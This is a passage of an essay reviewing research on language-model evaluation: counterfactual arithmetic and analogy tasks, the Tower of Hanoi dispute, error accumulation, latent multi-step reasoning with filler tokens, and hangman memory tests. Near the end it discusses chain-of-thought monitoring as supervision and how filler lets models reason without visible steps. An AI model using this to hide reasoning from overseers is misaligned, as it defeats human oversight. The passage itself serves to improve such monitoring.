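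Running code can remove an auxiliary demand or supply the missing ability, depending on which ability is being tested. GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to, and the code found the letters' positions but not the rule. That makes it a fairer aid than the list of objects, supplied by an outside program, that doubled GPT-4's score on ARC puzzles. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule once it had the positions. But converting the letters to numbers turns the puzzle into counting up from 21, a task as familiar as any in the training data, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 could see such patterns directly in unfamiliar material. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones, which is true, but the people in these studies did well without a computer to do the conversion.

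Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments avoids the argument about counting. It uses a puzzle from Webb's 2023 study, a grid of digits with one missing:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | ? |

Each row contains the same three digits, so the answer is 5. In the original puzzles, the gap was always in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random place, which adds no counting, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed either score, so unfamiliar symbols weren't enough to cause a failure.

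A gap at the end suits a language model because the answer is the next piece of text. With the gap elsewhere, the model has to go back to it after reading the rest of the grid. One could call this an auxiliary demand, which the prompt made harder to meet by asking for only the answer. But the effect of moving the gap also suggests that GPT-4 scored higher on the original puzzles partly because it could continue the text.

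### What a newer model's success would show

GPT-4's base-9 scores come from a March 2023 model and are poor evidence about current ones. But training a model to reason doesn't automatically remove this kind of gap. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. On problems whose premises contradicted known facts, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper reports that the models relied on memorized facts instead of applying the new premise. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for leading ones.

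If a new model gets every base-9 sum right, that shows a language model can learn base-9 addition. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had the ability all along, because the new model has different weights and training. Evidence about GPT-4 has to come from its own results, such as its score of 97.3% in base 8 after one example and its success with code.

The new model may also have become familiar with the unusual version of the task. Wu and colleagues published their problems in 2023, and developers can easily generate millions of base-9 sums for training. Researchers can test whether the model's method is now general by changing the rule again, for instance to base 13 or a newly shuffled alphabet. If the score stays about the same, the method is probably general.

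### What a fair comparison with people requires

People do worse on unfamiliar versions too. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, people and GPT-4 without code both found the shuffled alphabet harder when letters moved two places instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell made some puzzles harder by adding another change, such as doubling every letter in the second string, and people's average fell from 75.4% to 35.8%. People also did worse with symbols than with letters. On the hardest puzzles, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, and neither got much worse when the alphabet changed, because their scores were already low. Only the easier puzzles are therefore useful for comparing how well people and models cope with a change.

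The comparison also depends on which people are tested. GPT-3 beat the university students in Webb's original study, but the paid online participants in Lewis and Mitchell's study did better than those students on the simple puzzles and usually better than the GPT models. Comparing how much each group's score drops when the rule changes is safer than comparing scores on the new version alone. On the simple puzzles, people's scores still dropped less than the models' did.

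The human volunteers also had more time than the models. Lewis and Mitchell expected them to need 20 to 30 minutes for 14 puzzles, or roughly two minutes each. The models' prompt ended with an open bracket, so the first thing a model wrote was the start of its answer. Lewis and Mitchell report the volunteers' accuracy but not their speed, and the volunteers may have kept up their scores by slowing down on the strange alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell defend the short prompt by noting that Webb's team had made its original claims with similar prompts. When they gave the models the same kind of instructions and practice puzzle that the volunteers received, the models did worse than with the short prompt.

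Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse in base 9 under time pressure but would get the sums right given enough time. They didn't test anyone. Base-9 addition would suit a fair comparison because most adults can add but have never used base 9. Researchers could give people and models the same explanation and worked example, let both write out as much as they liked, and record how much time or text each needed.

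## The Tower of Hanoi written out move by move

On the letter-string puzzles, GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could run code. A more prominent argument about code began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that leading models failed the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, once it had about eight disks. Critics replied that the same models could easily write a program that solves it. Apple's test accepted only a complete list of moves, which gets long very quickly as disks are added.

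### The puzzle and its shortest solution

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, which starts on the first peg with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks:

1. Move the top N − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
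3. Move the N − 1 disks from the middle peg onto the largest disk.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the player solves them in the same way, and so on down to a single disk. A method that uses smaller versions of itself is called recursive. If M(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then M(1) = 1 and M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, so M(N) = 2^N − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are together on one of the other pegs. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and twenty take more than a million.

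Apple's test represented each move as three numbers: the disk, the peg it left and the peg it went to, with the pegs numbered 0 to 2. The answer for two disks is (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 2), (1, 1, 2).

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules, and wrote programs to check every move. They mainly tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. These included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to about 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed only replies in the requested format, so errors like a missing bracket can't explain the failures.

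Accuracy fell to about zero at very different lengths:

| Puzzle | Task | Size at which models failed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move the stack to the third peg | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping | About 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | About 3 pairs | 11 |

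In the fourth puzzle, Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44% with four blocks and about zero with 30.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they began to fail, they started writing less, although most were far below the token limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models' reasoning scales.

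They also put an algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and accuracy collapsed at about the same sizes as before. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence because its prompt gave the three-step method above. The algorithm for Checker Jumping tried every possible move and backed out of dead ends, so a model following it still had to search for the solution.

### Lawsen's comment, claim by claim

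A few days later, a comment on the paper went viral. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the failures came from the design of the test, and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to the news site The Decoder, he later said that the comment was a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen says he intended it as "obvious satire", but adds that Lawsen nevertheless identified real problems with Apple's paper. The comment's claims are specific enough to check one at a time.

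The best-known claim is that the full list of moves was too long for the models to write. At about 10 tokens per move, the lengths are:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a score of zero on 13 or more disks doesn't measure a model's ability, because the full list of moves doesn't fit. But the models were already failing at eight or nine disks, where the list fits easily. The first version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models write out the whole list again at each step of their reasoning. Lawsen corrected this after readers pointed out the mistake. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their paper.

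Lawsen then argued that models stop early because the list *seems* too long. He cites an attempt to repeat the test in which a model broke off and wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer short. This may partly explain why the models wrote less on large puzzles, but it doesn't explain their wrong moves. A model that stops to save space should leave a short list of correct moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten.

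Lawsen was right about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple's researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving it. They have since dropped those sizes. Correcting the mistake doesn't change the main result, because the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and the three-pair puzzle does have a solution. On that puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid crossings only up to about the fourth of the eleven.

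He also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution at all, while the grader accepted any correct one. The later version of Apple's paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum". Asking for the shortest solution could have lowered scores, but neither paper measured the effect.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give a reliable percentage. The result is believable, but people disagree about what it means.

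### What writing the program shows

The program is a few lines long and follows the three steps above almost word for word. It is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models had probably seen many copies in training. A model could reproduce it from memory without being able to follow it for 255 moves. In the analogy tests, code found the positions of the letters, but GPT-4 still had to find the rule. Here, the computer running the program carries out all the steps that Apple's test was checking.

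The program therefore shows that the models knew the standard solution, but not that they could carry it out. Apple's experiment also suggests this, because including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models had trouble executing a method they already knew, and "reasoning collapse" is too broad a name for that. A harder test of whether they understand the method would be to ask for a program that solves the puzzle under different rules, such as a ban on moves directly between the two outer pegs.

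Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that tests AI models, argued in a post quoted by The Decoder that a model which explains the puzzle and writes a working program has a functional understanding of it, even if this differs from a person's. He noted that people catch a ball using rules of thumb rather than by solving equations, and he doesn't think this makes them ignorant. He saw the models' shorter reasoning on large puzzles as good judgment, because writing thousands of moves by hand invites mistakes. He also questioned judging a language model without a code interpreter when chatbots such as ChatGPT come with one.

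Shojaee and colleagues answered the general point about tools with the example of a maths exam, in which a teacher who asks for an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student can work it out. That is a fair reason to ban code from their test. But Chan is right that the ban makes the test a poor guide to what people can do with a chatbot. His explanation for the shorter reasoning fits 15 disks better than eight, because the list of moves for eight disks takes up only about 4% of the token limit.

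The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked why, after such results, anyone should see these models as the main route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The software developer Simon Willison answered that he cares only whether the models are useful, and that they already are, whether or not they can solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus replied that he can accept that the models have some use and still challenge claims that AGI is imminent. How much the puzzle results support his doubts depends on why the models fail. If they fail because of occasional slips in a long list of moves, a small improvement in accuracy could fix much of the problem.

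### How small errors add up

A single wrong move spoils the whole list. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, then the probability of a perfect list is:

P(perfect list) = p^(2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
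| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect list falls from 77% with eight disks to 60% with nine and 36% with ten. A model's score can therefore collapse over a few sizes even if its accuracy per move stays the same.

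DeepSeek-R1's results fit this well. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. For nine disks, the formula predicts a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of failing all 25 attempts is more than 40%, so its actual score of about zero is consistent with the formula.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit the formula. It was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means it solved 95% of the puzzles, the formula predicts about 66% with eight disks, but Claude scored about zero. Its accuracy per move must have been lower on the longer puzzle.

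Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token selection caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable token. It failed slightly sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. This is good evidence that unlucky picks weren't the main cause, but errors could still have added up, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

Models that go wrong by the fourth move in River Crossing are having trouble with the rules or the plan. Accumulated errors can't explain these failures, because even 99% accuracy per move would give a perfect answer about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few examples in training because larger versions of this puzzle are rare online. Whatever the reason, River Crossing is a better example of a missing ability than the Tower of Hanoi.

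### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied execution on its own by designing a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one or more words per turn and asked for the running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. They chose short words and small numbers so that tokenization would cause few errors.

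When given one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning, nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of p per step would have a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps without a mistake, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy. The tested models' accuracy per turn, however, fell as the task went on.

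The researchers suspected that earlier mistakes were causing later ones, so they replaced the models' previous answers with their own, some deliberately wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the worse the models did, although the sum on turn 100 was no harder. Larger models handled long conversations better, but not conversations full of mistakes. This makes sense for a program trained to predict likely text, because another wrong answer is a likely continuation after many wrong ones.

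Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't have this problem. They worked out each turn separately, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. The reasoning models in Apple's test may still have had the problem, because they had to write hundreds of moves in one reply.

Sinha and colleagues also checked whether failures to follow the answer format explained the fall in accuracy. For most models, about 10% of replies lacked the answer tags or a valid whole number between them, too few to explain the fall. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which often wrote a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" inside the tags. The researchers counted this as an error because they had banned written working, so this model's score partly reflects the format.

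With reasoning allowed, they looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. Leading models of the same year thus differed greatly in how long they could carry out a simple task. GPT-5 still might not have been able to write out 2,176 disk moves, because a list of moves is harder to rearrange or shorten than a sum.

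### A million moves, one at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. Their software prompted the model separately for each move, giving it the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position. The software asked at least three times per move and accepted an answer once it had come up three more times than any other.

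If errors are independent and each wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, the probability of getting through s steps with a required lead of k votes is:

P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate, the chance of a million perfect moves is practically zero with a single vote per move. It rises to 35% if voting on each move continues until one option leads by two votes, and to 99.9% if it must lead by three. A modest amount of checking at each step can therefore make up for an error rate that would otherwise make a mistake almost certain in a long list of moves.

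More surprisingly, the error rate on single moves barely changed as the number of disks grew. This is strong evidence that the models' trouble with larger towers comes from having to write the whole solution in one go.

But the software also stored the position between moves, cleared away old text and counted the votes. The experiment shows that gpt-4.1-mini can reliably make a single move when given the strategy, but making a million in a row took both the model and the software.

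Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asked the model again. When they repaired the format instead, they found more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. In the tests with JSON and fixed phrases, a strict grader often rejected correct answers, but in this task a broken format was often a sign that the model had become confused, so discarding the reply made the system more accurate.

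### A retest with newer models

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping again to test newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to a low level of reasoning. They always gave the models a strategy. For Checker Jumping, it was a rule for choosing a good move from the current position, which is much easier to follow than the search in the Apple researchers' prompt.

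Asking for one move at a time generally worked better than asking for the whole solution. GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles, where it did better when it could write any number of moves before starting a new reply. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any single move was at most 8%, low enough for voting to correct the errors.

Voting worked less well on Checker Jumping. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but on the larger boards they got a few moves wrong more than half the time. More votes can't fix such a move, because the wrong answer usually wins the vote. With 12 checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes 168 moves, and o4-mini with voting solved it in 16% of attempts. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, and combined its predictions from neighbouring positions. This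 raised its success rate to 56%.

The models mostly struggled with different moves, so the puzzle alone doesn't make a move hard. o4-mini's errors were usually in writing down the new board, not in choosing the move. The board is a row of letters, with an R for each red checker and a B for each blue one. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave out an R from a long run, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Apple's original test asked only for the moves, so a miscopied board could have caused errors there only if the model miscopied it while reasoning.

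Pushkin and Abbé suggest giving each checker its own number, as the disks in the Tower of Hanoi have. They haven't tested this, but the experiment would be easy to run, and it would be fair because numbering the checkers doesn't give away which move to make. If the errors disappeared, the row of identical letters would be the cause.

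## Reasoning without writing the steps down

Apple's researchers tested models on puzzles whose solutions took hundreds of moves to write out. Other tests let a model write only its answer, so any intermediate steps have to happen inside the network. Models usually do worse when they can't write out their steps, but some can still work through two or three.

### What happens before a token appears

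A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer updates that list using the hidden states of that token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but it can use only the results of earlier layers. If each step of a problem depends on the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do before it has to produce a token, and that number is the same for easy and hard questions. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the first layer, and the model can use every layer again for the next step.

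Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out how long a chain of simple operations can be between one token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters and a text of T tokens, the chain can't be longer than:

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 operations. Each operation is tiny (adding four numbers takes two operations in a row), and the formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't mean the model can reason through 11,000 steps without writing them down.

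Theorists have also studied how much written steps add. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a model with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows that the number of steps has to keep up with the length of the question, because steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of that length. These proofs deal with questions of unlimited length, so they don't show which short questions a particular model will get wrong.

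### A question with two steps

Suppose a model has to answer immediately when asked in which village the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was born. Roughly, this has to happen inside it:

1. The earlier layers recognize the title and retrieve the author, Jane Austen.
2. Later layers use "Jane Austen" to retrieve her birthplace, Steventon.
3. The last layers turn this into the first token of the answer.

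If the layers that store Austen's birthplace come before the ones that retrieve her name, the model retrieves the name too late to look up the birthplace. A model that can write "Jane Austen" first avoids this problem because it then reads the name as input, starting from the first layer.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues that supports this account. Biran's team took questions that a model had got wrong, copied the model's internal activity from a late layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue from there. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, so in those cases the model had the information it needed but too few layers left to use it.

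A correct answer about Austen doesn't prove that the model took both steps, since its training text may well have included a sentence saying that the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was born in Steventon. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in.

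They invented 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training also included the two-step question and its answer, to teach the models the task. The test used the other 243, for which the models had seen only the single facts. All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they could not, their accuracy was at chance, which was close to zero.

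The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If models stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to learn the first facts in its earlier layers and the second facts in later ones, and it still failed. They suspect that the model learns "Hay" as a word to produce after "Russ", in an internal form that it can't use to look up where Hay was born.

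The models did better when they had learned the facts in other ways. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B learned an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and had to combine it with a real fact it already knew, such as who created that language. It correctly answered over 99% of the questions about the invented facts, about 65% of those about the real facts, and about 20% of the two-step questions. It would have scored about 64% on the two-step questions if it had combined every pair of facts it knew, so it combined roughly a third of them. The answers couldn't have appeared in earlier text, because the people were invented. The suspected mismatch between internal forms doesn't explain why the model does better when one fact is real, and Balesni and colleagues leave that question open.

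Llama also scored above chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt along with facts about ten other chains. The shared-document result is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning, because a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to connect Russ directly with Showing. In the prompt experiment, Llama had no training on the facts, so it had to make the connection when it read the question.

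As with the reversal curse, a model can use a fact in one setting but not in another. On its own, the experiment with separately learned facts would have suggested that models can't do any two-step reasoning in their hidden state.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. The model passes each dot through all its layers and can use the hidden states to calculate something about the question. But unlike a written step, a dot doesn't carry a result back to the first layer. Filler can therefore let a model do more calculations in parallel, but it hardly lengthens the chain of calculations that depend on each other.

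Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a puzzle in which extra room of this kind should help. The model sees a list of numbers and has to say whether any three of them add up to all zeros, adding each digit separately and dropping the tens. With 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes:

- 73 + 27 gives 90, because 7 + 2 is 9, and 3 + 7 is 10, which leaves 0.
- 90 + 10 gives 00.

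Each dot can process one pair of numbers in parallel with the others, and the next layer can then search for a third number that completes a pair. Pfau and colleagues trained a tiny four-layer model with 34 million parameters. On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, it scored 66% without dots, close to guessing, and 100% with them.

The model learned this only with special training, in which half of the examples had the sums of the pairs written out where the dots would be. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, the dots didn't help. When each step in the written examples depended on the one before, the model failed in eight of nine runs to learn to use the dots.

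Filler did not improve the results of commercial models of that period, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on ordinary question-answering and maths tests. Pfau and colleagues warned that this might not hold for larger models.

### Filler and repeated questions in larger models

In late 2025 and early 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured how well leading models solved problems without a chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues report that he found that filler text improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, none of which had been specially trained to use it. On questions that required three steps, 300 tokens of counting ("1 2 3 …") raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) report in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that he also found that repeating the question could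 serve as filler.

Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in open-weight models, where they could also examine the hidden states:

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
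| Give the last letter of a name, such as that of the capital of Haryana | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain these gains. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numerical facts and add them, the researchers could read the first fact from its hidden states at the early dots, the second at later dots and the sum just before the answer. In questions it got wrong, the hidden states usually contained both facts but not the sum, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

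They then checked whether the model used what was stored at the dots. They took two questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the internal activity at the dots from the first question to the second. Among the model's candidate answers to the second question, the first question's answer rose from 96th place to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This is good causal evidence that the model did part of its work at the dots.

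Scores on the equations doubled with filler, even though the steps depend on each other. The filler probably helped the model carry out steps that already fitted into its layers. The intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without filler, only spread over more positions.

Not every gain from filler has this explanation. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code, and found gains of up to 13 points. Which filler helped depended on the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On multiplication, the fillers that hurt Qwen3-235B most without examples were among the best with ten examples. In one test without examples, multiplication improved even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question. The model couldn't have been working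 on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way.

Filler can also cause a format failure. Qwen3.5-397B got about 90% of the multiplication problems right without filler. With a list of animals or fruits as filler, it scored nearly zero, and the researchers found that it had switched from short answers to long replies.

Repeating the prompt can help for a simpler reason. A model reads from left to right, so if the answer options come before the question, it processes them without the question. In a second copy, it can process them with the question already in context. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), reports that when Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models were told not to reason, sending the whole prompt twice improved their results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. With reasoning turned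 on, repetition made little difference, perhaps because reasoning models often restate the request themselves.

An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating the question neither helped nor hurt on three datasets of factual and reading comprehension questions. It repeated only the question, not the whole prompt, and used older models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

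### Keeping a secret

The host in a game of hangman has to choose a word and stick to it while the other player guesses letters. A person can remember the word. When a chatbot says it has thought of one, the model works out its next reply from the conversation, which doesn't contain the word. Its earlier hidden states don't help, because two games with the same text so far have the same hidden states.

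A reasoning model hosting a game of hangman may choose a word in its chain of thought, but chat software usually discards the reasoning after each turn. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that a model in this position can't both keep its word secret and be sure of answering correctly. Suppose the board shows "_ A _ E" and the player guesses M. If the word is "game", the model has to fill in the M. If it is "cake", the model has to say there is no M. The model sees the same text either way, so the probability of each reply is the same whichever word it chose, and it can't be certain of replying correctly in both cases.

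The proof assumes that the model doesn't always choose the same secret word. A model that always chose "cake" could answer consistently without remembering anything, because the word would in effect be stored in its weights.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models actually choose a number when told to think of one. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked about one number per conversation, such as "Is it 4?", with 200 conversations for each number. A model that picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest should answer yes to "Is it 7?" 60% of the time and to "Is it 3?" 40% of the time. If a model does choose a number each time, its rates of yes answers for the ten numbers should add up to 100%, however it chooses.

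Eleven of the 17 models had a total of 0.05 or less, meaning that they denied almost every number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the right one, but this was a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. With ten numbers, most of its yes answers were for 7, which people also tend to pick.

In another of their experiments, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after an average of 75 questions and finished only 13.5% of the games without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model not storing an object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every turn and gave it the correct rankings by properties such as size and weight, it still finished only 27.5% of the games without a contradiction.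 Most of its contradictions must have had another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

They also used a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, then rearranges and removes some of them in its head. If it does this correctly, the last number left matches one it set aside earlier. Twelve models tried this without written reasoning, and the best succeeded in 26% of attempts. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time. It didn't need to keep any numbers in mind, because it could make up four at the end and work through the whole trick in its chain of thought.

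Baldelli and colleagues tested what happens when a model has somewhere to store a secret word. After four turns of hangman, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the board. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model passed. In the last column, the model had a private notepad that the software made it update every turn.

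| Model | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept | Private notepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The notes were usually shorter than 100 tokens. Four existing memory systems didn't help with hangman, because they were designed to store and look up what was said in a conversation, and nobody had said the secret word.

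A notepad for storing the secret didn't help every model much. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. The notepad raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 12% to 18%. Keeping all of Qwen3-32B's reasoning didn't help much either, so the model had some other difficulty with this game.

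### When the restriction is the point

A test of whether a model can solve a problem will understate its ability if it forbids written steps, just as it will if a JSON schema puts the answer first. Someone who wanted to know where Russ's spouse was born would have no reason to stop the model from writing the spouse's name, "Hay".

Many of these researchers forbid written steps because they want to measure how well a model reasons without them. One way to supervise an AI system is to read its chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour, which works only if the system can't do the same reasoning without writing it down. A low score on these tests reflects a real limit on the model's ability, and it is good news for this kind of supervision.

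Even so, the test can mismeasure this narrower ability. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro could nearly double its score on three-step questions without writing any meaningful steps, so a test without filler would have underestimated it. Memorized answers cause the opposite error by making a model look as if it had reasoned. Underestimates are more dangerous for supervision, so these tests should include filler and repeated questions even though few users would type them. Reasoning that isn't written down may still be detectable. Brauer and colleagues recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values from the models' hidden states on their four tasks, though this requires access to the weights.

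The hangman results should be interpreted differently, because better reasoning can't recover a word that the software never stored. Huang and colleagues regard notes and written reasoning as ways around the missing memory, and compare them to calculators, which haven't stopped schools from testing arithmetic. But a pupil can learn to do sums without a calculator, while a model that sees only the public conversation can't learn to remember a word that isn't in it. The model fails at hangman because the chat software doesn't keep the word, so we can learn little about the model from the test until it has a notepad.

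## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two interfaces, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released as the successor to its static grid puzzles. In 2026, a dispute arose over test software that discarded a model's earlier reasoning during the games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also kept its private reasoning and summarized long conversations.

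### How the games work

The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action each turn. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys and an undo key, and may be able to click on a cell. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so fast reflexes don't help. As with the static puzzles, people see a picture and models receive text.

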